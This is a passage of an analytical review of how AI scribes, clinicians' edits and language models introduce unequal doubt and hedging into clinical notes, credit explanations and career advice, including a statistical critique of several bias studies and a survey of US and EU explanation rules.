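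Newer studies look at real outcomes but can't show cause and effect. *Documentation of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records and Birth Outcomes* covers 18,897 patients who gave birth at two US hospitals between 2017 and 2019. Patients with stigmatizing language in their records had 36% higher odds of a cesarean despite being low-risk, 68% higher odds of heavy bleeding after birth and 23% higher odds of an infection called chorioamnionitis.

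A biased note could plausibly influence the decision to perform a cesarean. It is much less likely to cause heavy bleeding, which had the strongest association of the three. A difficult birth probably leads staff to write more notes, which gives them more chances to use a stigmatizing word. Staff may also have written some of those notes after the complication. The study's categories covered labeling patients as difficult, marginalizing them and giving them orders, but not disbelieving them.

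Patients can now read most of their own notes, so wording may also affect whether they trust their doctors. Lee and colleagues cite a survey of 22,959 patients who had read their notes, about 10% of whom felt judged or offended by something they read. Only 2% of those surveyed were Black, according to Barcelona and colleagues, so the survey provides little evidence of how often Black patients feel that way.

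## Clinical notes drafted by AI and edited by clinicians

When clinicians edit notes drafted by an ambient scribe, they add more words of doubt than they remove. The best evidence comes from tens of thousands of drafts at one Californian health system. No published study of such drafts appears to have compared groups of patients, so nobody can yet tell whether clinicians add more doubt to some patients' notes than to others'. In the closest test, researchers swapped the gender in written care records and asked AI models to summarize them, and the results depended on the model.

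### From a conversation to a signed note

An ambient scribe records the visit, often on the clinician's phone. Speech recognition software transcribes the recording, and the system labels who said what. A language model then drafts sections of the note from the transcript. At the University of California, Irvine, it can draft up to four sections: the history of the present illness (the patient's story), the physical exam, the results, and the assessment and plan (the clinician's diagnosis and next steps). The clinician chooses which sections to put in the record, edits them and signs the note.

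The wording can change at every stage. Suppose a patient says she has taken her pills "most days, I think". The draft could read "takes her pills most days", "reports taking her pills most days" or "believes she takes her pills most days". Her doctor might then change "reports" to "states", or write that she is "apparently" taking them. All of these are defensible, but they would give the next doctor different levels of confidence in her account.

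Errors begin with the transcript. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on simulated visits in which transcripts contained an average of 13.9 errors, about a fifth of which reached the note. *Beyond Time Saved*, an article about AI scribes for nurses, describes a test of four speech recognition systems on home health visits. All four performed significantly worse for Black patients than for White patients, and the gap was widest for emotional and social language. A model that receives a garbled sentence might leave it out, guess or write something vague. No study appears to have checked whether the resulting drafts express more doubt.

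The system can also credit a statement to the wrong person. For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 Irvine clinicians who used the AI scribe Abridge. One draft gave a patient the transplant history of a spouse. Another presented the clinician's diagnosis "as if the patient said it", which can create unintended doubt by making a doctor's finding look like the patient's own theory. Drafts can also remove doubt. One clinician described saying "possibly" during a visit and finding the diagnosis written as definite.

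Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* that most AI scribes have no direct access to the patient's chart. The scribes therefore have to infer even a patient's gender from the conversation. One doctor quoted in *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* (2025) records a one-line introduction before entering the room so that the tool gets the pronouns right. Without access to the chart, a scribe will also rarely have the patient's recorded race, although a name, a dialect or a passing remark could suggest it.

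Clinicians vary widely in how much of an AI draft they change. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 physicians who volunteered to try an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis. In the 960 notes with editing data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, with averages for individual physicians ranging from 1.9% to 69.3%. They signed 14.9% of the notes unchanged, so the model's wording entered the record as drafted.

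### Stigmatizing terms in drafts and final notes

Zhou and colleagues compared drafts from two vendors' AI scribes with the sections that clinicians signed in Irvine's outpatient clinics between late 2023 and mid-2025. They excluded 32,034 of the 98,331 pairs because the final section was blank, then searched the remaining 66,297 for 251 terms that earlier research had classed as stigmatizing.

At least one listed term appeared in 21.4% of drafts and 24.0% of final sections. In 4,074 pairs only the final section contained one, and in 2,371 only the draft did. The share rose more in the assessment and plan (from 18.1% to 21.9%), where clinicians record their own judgment, than in the history (from 28.5% to 30.3%). The table shows four words that can express doubt, along with "control", the most common term on the list.

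| Term | Mentions in drafts | Mentions in final sections | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "states" | 360 | 1,674 | 67 | 1,176 |
| "apparently" | 38 or fewer | 1,148 | 8 or fewer | 853 |
| "believes" | 3,440 | 3,251 | 619 | 481 |
| "unsure" | 1,841 | 1,594 | 474 | 252 |
| "control" | 6,935 | 6,404 | 1,101 | 831 |
| All 251 terms | 19,877 | 23,116 | 4,014 | 7,253 |

(The rows for single words don't add up exactly, probably because the researchers counted a word as added only if the draft section lacked it altogether.)

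"States" and "apparently" account for about three-quarters of the net increase in listed terms. "Apparently" almost never appeared in the drafts, so clinicians added nearly every instance in the final notes.

The count of listed terms includes neutral uses. "Control" makes up 35% of all mentions in the drafts and is usually neutral, as in "her blood pressure is under good control". "Failure" is often part of "heart failure", and "aggressive" can describe a tumor. These neutral uses help explain why a quarter of final sections contain a listed term, a far higher share than Beach and colleagues or Himmelstein and colleagues found for whole notes. But "control" did not cause the increase in mentions between draft and final version, which was 16% for all terms and 29% when "control" was excluded.

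The increase in "states" is hard to interpret. "Reports" and "denies" are among the most common words in medical notes, yet neither is among the 30 most frequent terms in the drafts, so the list almost certainly leaves them out. If it does, a clinician who changes "reports" to "states" is counted as adding a stigmatizing term, although the two words mean nearly the same thing. Some of the 1,176 additions could therefore reflect clinicians' habits of wording.

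"Apparently" is stronger evidence of doubt, because writers use it for statements they have not confirmed. It does not always mean they doubt the patient's honesty, though. "She apparently had a scan in May" may mean only that the other hospital has not sent the results. "Unsure" often describes the patient's uncertainty instead of the clinician's, as in "she is unsure when the pain began".

Clinicians rarely added words that express open disbelief. They added "unreliable" 13 times, "adamant" 12 times and "poor historian" 11 times, a combined rate of about once in 1,800 sections. "Claims" and "insists" are not among the 30 terms that clinicians added most often, so if they were counted, clinicians added each no more than 11 times.

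"Believes" came mainly from the AI. The drafts contained about 5 mentions per 100 sections, while the word appeared in fewer than 1% of the human-written hospital admission notes that Lee and colleagues searched. The settings differ too much for a precise comparison, but AI scribes may use "believes" more often than clinicians do, perhaps because patients share many of their own theories in conversation. Guo and colleagues found clinicians deleting or rewriting clauses such as "which she believes are related to her thyroid condition".

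It is debatable whether "believes" stigmatizes anyone. Researchers who study disbelief in medical records used it in the neutral versions of the notes for *Artificial Intolerance*, an experiment described below. The word suits a patient's theory about a cause ("she believes stress brought it on") but not something the patient knows directly ("she believes she is in pain"), and counting how often it appears doesn't distinguish the two uses.

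Zhou and colleagues conclude that clinicians' edits can add more stigmatizing language than they remove. That is correct for the terms on their list, but it doesn't mean that scribes have made records more stigmatizing. The study did not include notes from before clinicians used the scribes, and the same clinicians may have used these words at least as often when they wrote the whole note themselves.

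### Hedges that clinicians add

In a companion study, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, the same research group (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counted hedges in 62,811 pairs of sections using a list of 536 terms. They focused on passages that clinicians had reworded, leaving aside whole sentences that were deleted or inserted. In these passages, the AI's wording contained 6,990 hedges and the clinicians' contained 10,381.

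Most of this increase in hedging reflects longer text, although Zhou and colleagues read it as a shift toward greater uncertainty. The reworded passages averaged 3.8 words per section before editing and 5.45 after. These averages imply about 2.9 hedges per 100 words in the AI's version and 3.0 in the clinicians'. The sentences that clinicians inserted had a similar rate, about 3.1.

The study also scored whether the edits made each section more or less certain, and 3,440 sections became less certain while 2,516 became more certain. This score has the same weakness. The list of 536 terms, which includes words as common as "or" and "if", has 386 that express uncertainty and only 46 that express certainty, so adding text of any kind will tend to push the score toward uncertainty.

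Direct substitutions are better evidence because they don't depend on length. Clinicians most often changed "likely" to "possibly", which they did 71 times. The reverse is not among the ten most common substitutions, so it happened at most 19 times. Clinicians do sometimes weaken the AI's diagnoses, but 71 substitutions in 62,811 sections is not many. In the smaller content analysis by Guo and colleagues, people read the edits in 200 notes and found that 29 of 713 (4.1%) changed how certain a statement was.

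Many of these edits express warranted doubt. One clinician replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a muscle and skin disease, with a suspected drug reaction after a blood test came back negative. Others changed "due to" to "likely due to" when they had not confirmed the cause. In the interviews, clinicians also described hedging for legal protection. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" in case the diagnosis turned out to be wrong. A reader cannot tell from the note whether a hedge reflects medical evidence or legal caution.

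Hedges such as "possibly" and "likely" concern the diagnosis, whereas "apparently" and "states" more often concern the patient's account. Both kinds could be used unequally between patients, with different consequences. A woman whose chest pain is "possibly cardiac" might wait longer for a test than a man whose pain is "likely cardiac", even if her doctor believes her account.

### Comparisons between patient groups

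Neither Irvine study can show whether notes express more doubt about some groups of patients than others. Zhou and colleagues state that they did not examine how stigmatizing terms varied by race, sex, age or insurance, and the hedging study did not account for patients' characteristics. *Beyond Time Saved*, an October 2026 framework for evaluating AI scribes that shares its title with the nursing article, treats it as an open question whether scribes amplify, reduce or shift the disparities in notes written by people. It adds that most evaluations have covered English-speaking patients in straightforward visits.

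A comparison of notes by patient group would need to account for the doctor's specialty and the AI vendor. In the hedging study, obstetricians and gynecologists on average edited drafts toward uncertainty, while urologists edited them toward certainty. Gynecologists treat women and urologists treat mostly men, so comparing all women's notes with all men's would show a gap even if every doctor edited both the same way. Doctors also added different amounts of uncertainty to the two vendors' drafts, which could affect the comparison if clinics with different patients use different vendors.

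At Davis, Taylor and colleagues asked physicians to check 356 of their own AI-drafted notes for anything, included or omitted, that might lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable patients. The physicians flagged 4 notes (1.1%). This suggests that blatant bias is uncommon, but we can learn little from it about unequal doubt, which can be detected only by comparing many notes. A physician who reads "she believes the pain is worse at night" cannot tell whether the scribe would have written "the pain is worse at night" for a man.

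Rickman (2025) made that kind of comparison in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, using social workers' written assessments instead of recorded visits. He took assessments of 617 older people in London, created a male and a female version of each, and had four models summarize both versions at six lengths. Two of the models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, dated from 2024, and the other two were older models included for comparison.

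Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure, but Gemma showed several. Gemma often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the person ("Mr Smith has care needs"). It used the word "text" 5,042 times in summaries about women and 2,726 times in those about men. It used "unable" 276 times for women and 373 times for men, and "complex", usually to describe a medical history, 105 times for women and 167 times for men.

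The phrase "the text describes" works somewhat like an evidential, because it attributes a woman's needs to a document instead of stating them directly. A busy social worker might skip over it as filler. The omissions are more worrying. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Councils allocate care by need, so a vague summary could deprive a woman of help even though it contains no hedge.

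Gemma's summaries of women also scored as more positive in tone, probably because they mentioned fewer health problems. An auditor who relied on tone would have concluded that the model favored women.

Rickman's study is the best available evidence on gender in AI-written care records, but its setup differs considerably from an ambient scribe's. The models were small and are now old, and they worked from tidy written notes. The study also did not count hedges or vary race. It shows that two models released in the same year can behave very differently on the same records, so a reassuring test of one vendor's scribe would not show that another vendor's is unbiased.

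### How models respond to doubt in a note

AI also reads clinical notes to summarize a patient's history or suggest treatment. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether stigmatizing language in notes changes what a model recommends. Mary Catherine Beach and Somnath Saha, who worked on counting expressions of disbelief in clinicians' notes, helped design the experiment.

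The researchers wrote a neutral note for each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then replaced up to 21 phrases in each note with stigmatizing versions, seven for each of three types.

| Type | Neutral version | Stigmatizing version |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "He has been following a low-sodium diet" | "He claims to be following a low-sodium diet" |
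| Blame | "He also declined a referral" | "He also refused a referral" |
| Maligning | "Based on his own research, he believes he may have fibromyalgia" | "Based on a Google search, he has decided he has fibromyalgia" |

Each note came in 15 versions that varied in the type and amount of stigmatizing language, and each version was repeated for 128 patients who differed in characteristics such as name, age, gender and race. That made 1,920 questions per condition for each of nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models chose among four treatments, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. For knee pain, continuing the current plan scored 0, an MRI scan or a referral to a surgeon scored 50, and both together scored 100.

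All nine models tended to recommend less treatment after reading stigmatizing notes. A single stigmatizing sentence shifted the decisions significantly, and more sentences shifted them further. Sentences expressing doubt reduced treatment scores more than sentences blaming or maligning the patient. The effect was largest for fibromyalgia, which no scan or blood test can confirm, so a model must rely mostly on the patient's account. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 changed their decisions most and GLM 5.0 least. The paper's text ranks these effects but doesn't give their size in points, so their practical importance is hard to judge.

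The researchers also had each model fill in a questionnaire about its attitude to the patient, with questions such as how likely the patient was to exaggerate. Blame lowered these scores most. Doubt lowered them least, even though it did the most damage to treatment. A model's stated attitude is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat a patient.

Some clinical facts differ between the two versions of a note, although Huang and colleagues describe the objective clinical facts as identical. The vital signs and laboratory results are the same, but in the obesity note, an examination "limited by discomfort" became one with "poor effort", which is a different finding. In the sickle cell note, a patient who "sometimes" needed extra oxycodone became one who "frequently overuses" it.

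Rewording a fact as a patient's claim can change the evidence in a note, even if nothing else changes. The neutral cirrhosis note says the patient "has remained abstinent from alcohol for the past 18 months", while the other says he "claims" to have. Sobriety matters for a liver transplant, so a reader of the second note might reasonably want confirmation before referring him. Part of the drop in treatment could therefore be a sensible response to weaker evidence. This reasoning does not justify doubt about a patient's pain score.

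The scoring is also limited because it gives the most points for the most treatment, and an MRI scan plus a surgical referral is not always the best care for a sore knee. The results show that stigmatizing language led to less treatment, which is often but not always worse treatment.

The patients' race, gender, age and name had much smaller effects on the decisions than the wording did. Huang and colleagues conclude that bias in medical AI is shifting from open prejudice to the language of the notes. However, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites tests of emergency triage in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. These percentages count changes in either direction, so they don't show whether women or men fared worse, but they suggest that gender substantially affects some models'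 decisions. Another audit cited in the paper found harmful effects from homelessness and psychiatric history, but not from race, language or insurance.

### Rewriting the note

Huang and colleagues also tested two ways of protecting the decision, using the most affected model for each condition. In the first, the model reasoned at length before answering, whereas in the main experiment reasoning was off or at its lowest setting. In the second, the model followed definitions of doubt, blame and maligning to rewrite the note in neutral language, then based its decision on the rewrite.

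Reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it, and it helped less as the amount of stigmatizing language grew. With Gemini and the cirrhosis note, it made almost no difference at the highest amounts. Rewriting did worse than reasoning, and neither method improved the attitude scores much.

The researchers' explanation is that models have difficulty recognizing stigmatizing language even while it influences them. That may be right, but the instructions also barred the model from adding anything missing from the original note, and the stigmatizing versions left out information. In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient, who uses a wheelchair, had difficulty getting to an appointment. In the stigmatizing one, he "no-showed". A perfect rewrite could change this to "missed his appointment", but it could not restore the reason or turn "in our ED frequently" back into 8 to 10 pain crises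 a year. Scoring the rewritten notes for leftover doubt and for missing facts would show which problem matters more. If missing facts matter more, better detection of biased wording won't solve the problem, because only the clinician who saw the patient can restore them.

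## Reasons given for credit, hiring and other decisions

Lenders usually have to give applicants reasons for refusing a loan, and AI can draft those reasons. One study had five models explain the same decisions about people from different groups and reported a large disparity in hedging. But its method would find a disparity even if the models hedged equally about every group, so the result doesn't show that they hedged more about any group. A second study found that GPT-4 hedged more when giving career advice to younger men than to older US-born women, but career advice is not an evaluation of the person receiving it.

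### Loan memos and refusal letters

Credit narratives take two main forms. An internal memo, written before the decision, typically describes the applicant's income, debts, repayment history and collateral, then recommends approval or refusal. A refusal letter, written after the decision, gives the applicant the reasons.

Suppose a baker applies for a loan, and her accounts show that last year's profits were 1.6 times her existing loan payments. A memo without hedges might read, "Profits covered loan payments 1.6 times last year. She can afford the new loan." A hedged one might read, "Profits appear to have covered loan payments last year. She may be able to afford the new loan." Hedging about the new loan is reasonable because nobody can be sure about next year's profits. But there is no reason to hedge about last year's profits, which are in her accounts, and doing so could make a loan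 officer suspect a problem with the accounts.

An officer who reads the hedged memo might ask for more collateral, charge a higher rate or reject the applicant. The evidence for this is indirect. In the trivia experiment by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, a hedged opening led most people to look up the answer. A loan officer can likewise check the accounts, which would undo the effect, but banks use memos partly so that officers don't have to reread every file.

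In a refusal letter, hedging and vagueness are separate problems, as these invented examples show.

| | Firm | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | "Debt payments take 48% of your income. Our limit is 43%." | "Debt payments appear to take about 48% of your income, which may exceed our limit." |
| Vague | "You do not meet our standards." | "You may not meet our standards at this time." |

The baker could contest either specific letter, for example by showing that she has already repaid one of the debts. The vague letters, whether firm or hedged, give her nothing to check. A count of hedges would therefore miss much of what makes a refusal hard to contest. Hedging can still do some harm. If she reads only that her payments "may exceed" the limit, she can't tell whether lowering them would be enough.

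### Adverse action notices in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Regulation B, the federal rules that implement the act, also requires a lender to explain an "adverse action", such as refusing an application. The lender must normally notify the applicant within 30 days and either give its main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or to reach a qualifying credit score.

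The two vague letters in the table would therefore break the rules. The specific but hedged letter probably wouldn't, because Regulation B sets no standard for how certain the wording must be. Employers have no similar general duty under US federal law to give reasons to rejected job applicants.

Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit, but the federal guidance on how this duty applies to AI is no longer in force. On May 12, 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, withdrew 67 guidance documents, two of which concerned AI. One was Circular 2022-03, which covered lenders that use complex algorithms, including AI, in credit decisions. The US law firm Krieg DeVault explains in *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents* that under this circular, a lender could not excuse itself by arguing that its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand.

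The other, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), addressed whether lenders using AI may rely on the checklist of reasons in Regulation B's sample forms. The CFPB answered that they may not if the listed reasons don't accurately describe the real ones. Withdrawing the circulars removed the agency's interpretation of the rules but left the rules in place. NCLC (2025), a National Consumer Law Center article updated in May 2025, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations when they represent consumers in court.

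The CFPB made a larger change on April 22, 2026, when it published a final rule amending Regulation B, effective July 21. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) lists three major changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. The most relevant change is that, under the rule, ECOA does not cover "disparate impact", which means harm to one group from a practice that looks neutral. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

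Unequal hedging could be either disparate impact or disparate treatment. If a model hedges more about everyone with a short credit history, and recent immigrants more often have one, that would be a disparate impact, which the CFPB no longer pursues under ECOA. Some of those hedges would also be warranted, because a short history is weak evidence. If the model hedges more just because the applicant's name is Lakisha, that looks more like treating people differently because of race, which ECOA still prohibits. But an agency that looks for direct evidence of intent may have trouble finding it, because a language model produces the same kind of letter whether or not anyone at the bank intended it.

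Lenders still have legal reasons to check for both. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may disagree with the CFPB's interpretation. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) adds that lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws.

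### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about hiring as well as credit. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, they are entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems for recruitment and credit scoring, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

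In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The AI Act's general start date stayed at August 2, 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, so formally it already applies.

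In practice, Article 86 probably gives loan and job applicants little before December 2027. The postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

But the lender could also argue that its system is exempt. Under the amended act, the operator of a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date is covered only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.) Read literally, this exempts the credit-scoring systems that private lenders use today, and a lender that never significantly changes its system's design could stay exempt well after 2027.

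Article 86 may also not cover every AI-drafted explanation, because it applies to decisions based on an AI system's output. If a loan officer refuses an application unaided and then has a chatbot write the letter, the decision is not based on AI output. The article is more likely to apply if the officer read an AI-drafted memo before deciding. Even then, it requires a clear and meaningful explanation but has no stated requirement that explanations for different groups sound equally certain.

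An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, argues that the new right may add little in practice to the equivalent right in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. But the GDPR right mainly covers fully automated decisions, so it may not help an applicant when an officer considers an AI-drafted memo before deciding.

### A test with fixed decisions

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) tested whether models explain the same decision differently to different groups. Veldanda wrote 80 scenarios, 20 each for hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk. Each scenario stated a decision, such as refusing a loan, and the model only had to explain it. Every scenario had two versions that differed only in a name or another sign of the person's group. Of the 20 credit scenarios, eight varied race, five gender, four age, two religion and one a combination.

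Five models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B) explained both versions of every scenario, which made 400 pairs. Fixing the decision was sensible, because a model that has to decide for itself might hedge only out of indecision. The setup resembles a bank where an officer makes the decision and AI writes the refusal letter. It is less like an internal memo written before anyone has decided.

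Veldanda measured hedging with a weighted count:

hedging score = (sum of the weights of all hedges in the explanation) / (number of words)

The weights run from 1 to 3. The table gives some of the words for each.

| Weight | Examples |
|---|---|
| 3 | "uncertain", "unclear", "cannot determine", "insufficient", "questionable" |
| 2 | "might", "could", "possibly", "perhaps", "appears to" |
| 1 | "may", "generally", "typically", "often", "usually" |

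A 100-word explanation with one "insufficient" and two uses of "may" would have a total weight of 5 and a score of 0.05.

The list works poorly for credit decisions. "Insufficient" has the highest weight, but "your income is insufficient" is a firm, unhedged reason. Regulation B's sample form includes "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" as a standard reason. A letter that copied this wording would score higher than one with the wording "your income might be too low", even though the second is more hedged.

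The list also omits a hedge used in the paper's opening example. Veldanda imagines two equally qualified candidates. The White man is told which leadership experience is "not clearly evidenced", while the Black woman is told only that she "does not appear to meet" the requirements. The list contains "appears to" but not "appear to", so the woman's explanation would score zero. The man's might score higher, because "not clear" is on the list and a simple text search would find it inside "not clearly".

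The scores within a pair differed by 0.0096 on average, roughly the effect of one extra "insufficient" in a 300-word explanation. Veldanda reports an effect size (*d*) of 0.81 for this difference and calls it large.

### Why the reported disparity is not evidence of bias

For the effect size of 0.81, Veldanda took the absolute difference between the two scores in each pair, so the figure doesn't measure whether one group received more hedges than another. An extra hedge about a woman and an extra hedge about a man both count as positive, so they add up when they should cancel out. Four invented pairs, scored in hedges per 100 words, show the problem.

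| Pair | Group A | Group B | Signed difference | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.3 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0 | 0.3 |

Both groups receive the same amount of hedging on average. But the absolute differences have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.115, so Veldanda's method would give a *d* of 2.6.

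Larger samples don't solve this. Suppose a model has no group bias, and the signed differences are pure noise that follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ. The absolute differences then have these properties:

average = σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

standard deviation = σ × √(1 − 2/π) ≈ 0.60σ

*d* = 0.80σ / 0.60σ ≈ 1.32

An unbiased model would therefore get a *d* of about 1.32, well above the usual threshold for a large effect. This value is the same however much the model's wording varies, because σ cancels out.

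All eight of Veldanda's measures have a *d* below this level, between 0.46 and 0.86. The values are low because most pairs in the real data differed a little and a few differed enormously. The extreme pairs raise the standard deviation more than the average, which lowers *d*. The low values therefore don't show that the models were less biased than chance would predict.

The tiny p-values are no better evidence. Veldanda tested whether the typical absolute difference was greater than zero, which it almost has to be, because an absolute difference can't be negative. If all 400 pairs differ, the test gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁷, however small the differences are. The published p-values range from about 10⁻⁶⁷ to 10⁻⁶² and seem to depend mainly on how many pairs had identical scores. The one for hedging is roughly what the test would give if about 20 of the 400 pairs had tied.

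Very short replies probably inflated some of the gaps. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other. A nine-word reply that includes "insufficient" scores 3/9, or 0.33, about 35 times the average gap. This may partly explain why Qwen3 had the largest hedging differences of the five models, with an average of 0.0226 in the hiring scenarios.

### Signed differences

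Veldanda reports signed differences for five measures, but hedging isn't one of them. With absolute differences, all 40 combinations of measure and type of group were statistically significant. With signed differences, only 4 of 25 were, and chance alone would produce one or two, since the results were apparently not corrected for the number of comparisons.

Explanations about women were on average 17 words longer than those about men and included about one more reason. Explanations about Muslims included about 1.5 fewer reasons than those about Christians and were somewhat more complex in language, but only eight scenarios varied religion. None of the five measures differed significantly between White people and racial minorities, although more pairs (145) varied race than any other trait.

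The models may have hedged more about one group, but the absolute differences don't show which one, and they are equally compatible with no bias. A longer explanation can also contain more hedges at the same hedging rate. Veldanda saved every response, so the signed difference in hedging should be easy to calculate.

The study also lacks a baseline for ordinary variation in wording. Veldanda set the models to choose the most likely next word each time (a "temperature" of zero), so running the same prompt twice would usually give nearly the same text. But even a small change to a prompt can lead to different text. Replacing one White man's name with another would have shown how much the wording varies within the same group. If most of the gaps come from this ordinary variation, that would also help explain why adding fairness instructions in two prompts did not significantly reduce the hedging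 differences.

The study is better evidence that some models explain decisions inconsistently. The two explanations in a pair differed in length by an average of 74 words for Qwen3 and 13 for Llama 3.3. An applicant who receives fewer than ten words of explanation will struggle to contest a refusal, even if short explanations occur by chance and are equally likely for every group. A bank could reasonably prefer a model whose explanations stay stable when only the name changes.

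Veldanda presents the measures as an audit tool for the AI Act's August 2026 deadline, which the Digital Omnibus has since moved for these systems. The paper also relies on Article 13 of the act, which covers the information a system's maker must give the organizations using it. The affected person's right to an explanation is in Article 86.

### Hedging in career advice

Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) reported which groups received more hedges in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*. They wrote 30 requests for career advice and began each with a description of the user, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional." The descriptions combined two ages, two genders and two nationalities (US-born and immigrant) to make eight identities. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B answered each request once per identity, in about 150 words. The researchers ran the test in December 2025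 and January 2026, using a version of GPT-4 from January 2024. Software counted uses of 18 hedges, such as "might", "perhaps" and "it depends".

GPT-4 hedged more with younger men than with older US-born women. The effect size was 0.50 for US-born younger men (p = 0.012) and 0.41 for immigrant younger men (p = 0.033). Llama's largest hedging gaps were not statistically significant.

Amiri-Margavi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct these p-values for the number of comparisons, and they describe the findings as exploratory. Eight identities make 28 pairs, so we would expect one or two significant hedging gaps per model even if identity had no effect. A strict correction for 28 comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0018, which neither result meets. Both results also compare younger men with the same group, older US-born women, who received the fewest hedges from GPT-4.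 If that group's count was low by chance, both gaps would be too large.

The number of hedges was also very small. The paper describes its figures as rates per 100 words, but they are almost certainly hedges per reply, because every average in the table is a multiple of one-thirtieth, as it would be if whole numbers were averaged over 30 replies. If so, GPT-4 used 12 hedges in its 30 replies to older US-born women, 22 in those to younger US-born men and 23 in those to younger immigrant men, so the main result depends on a difference of 10 or 11 hedges.

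Adding up the groups uses more of the data. Each figure in this table is the total number of hedges in 120 replies, calculated from the published averages.

| Comparison | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Younger / older | 81 / 57 | 38 / 37 |
| Men / women | 73 / 65 | 31 / 44 |
| Immigrant / US-born | 72 / 66 | 41 / 34 |

GPT-4's hedging seems to have varied more with age than with gender. The comparison between younger men and older women mixes age and gender, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 hedged more with men. Llama showed almost no difference by age and used more hedges with women. If hedges occurred independently, chance would produce a gap as large as GPT-4's age gap about 4% of the time. Among six comparisons, at least one result that unusual would occur by chance about one time in five.

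Even a well-established gap in hedging would be hard to apply to evaluations of people, because a hedge in advice ("you might ask for a raise") can be a courtesy, as in feedback on student essays. A more cautious suggestion could also be warranted for a younger employee, who may have less bargaining power. Testing whether GPT-4 expresses more doubt about younger men would require requests from managers asking it to describe those men.

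## How unequal doubt enters a document and carries into a decision

Unequal doubt can enter an AI-assisted evaluation through the notes a person gives the model, the model's response to a name or pronoun, the person's edits to the draft, or the reader's judgment. No published study appears to have tracked a hedge through all four points to a decision. Hiring experiments suggest that differences in letters can disadvantage women even when recruiters treat identical letters alike regardless of gender, but those experiments did not measure hedges. A rough calculation from human-written letters suggests that extra doubt alone disadvantages women very little on average.

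### Where doubt can enter

Suppose Emily and Greg are engineers with the same record. Their manager's notes might call Greg "ready to lead" and Emily "probably ready to lead", and the model might copy the difference. Even if the notes are identical, the model might write that Emily "appears ready". The manager could also add "with support" when editing Emily's draft. If both reviews say "probably", a promotion panel could dismiss the word as a habit of speech in Greg's but treat it as a warning in Emily's.

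The table shows what researchers have tested at each point. "None" means that no published test appears to exist.

| Document | Notes | Model's response to a name or pronoun | Edits | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference letter | None | Mao and colleagues found no significant gender gap in tentative words | None | Madera and colleagues measured the effect of one doubtful sentence |
| Performance review | None | Textio swapped pronouns but did not count hedges | None | None |
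| Clinical note | None | Rickman swapped gender in care records but did not count hedges | Zhou and colleagues counted hedges, but not by patient group | Goddu's experiment found weaker pain treatment after a hostile note |
| Credit narrative | None | Veldanda scored hedges but did not report which group received more | None | None |

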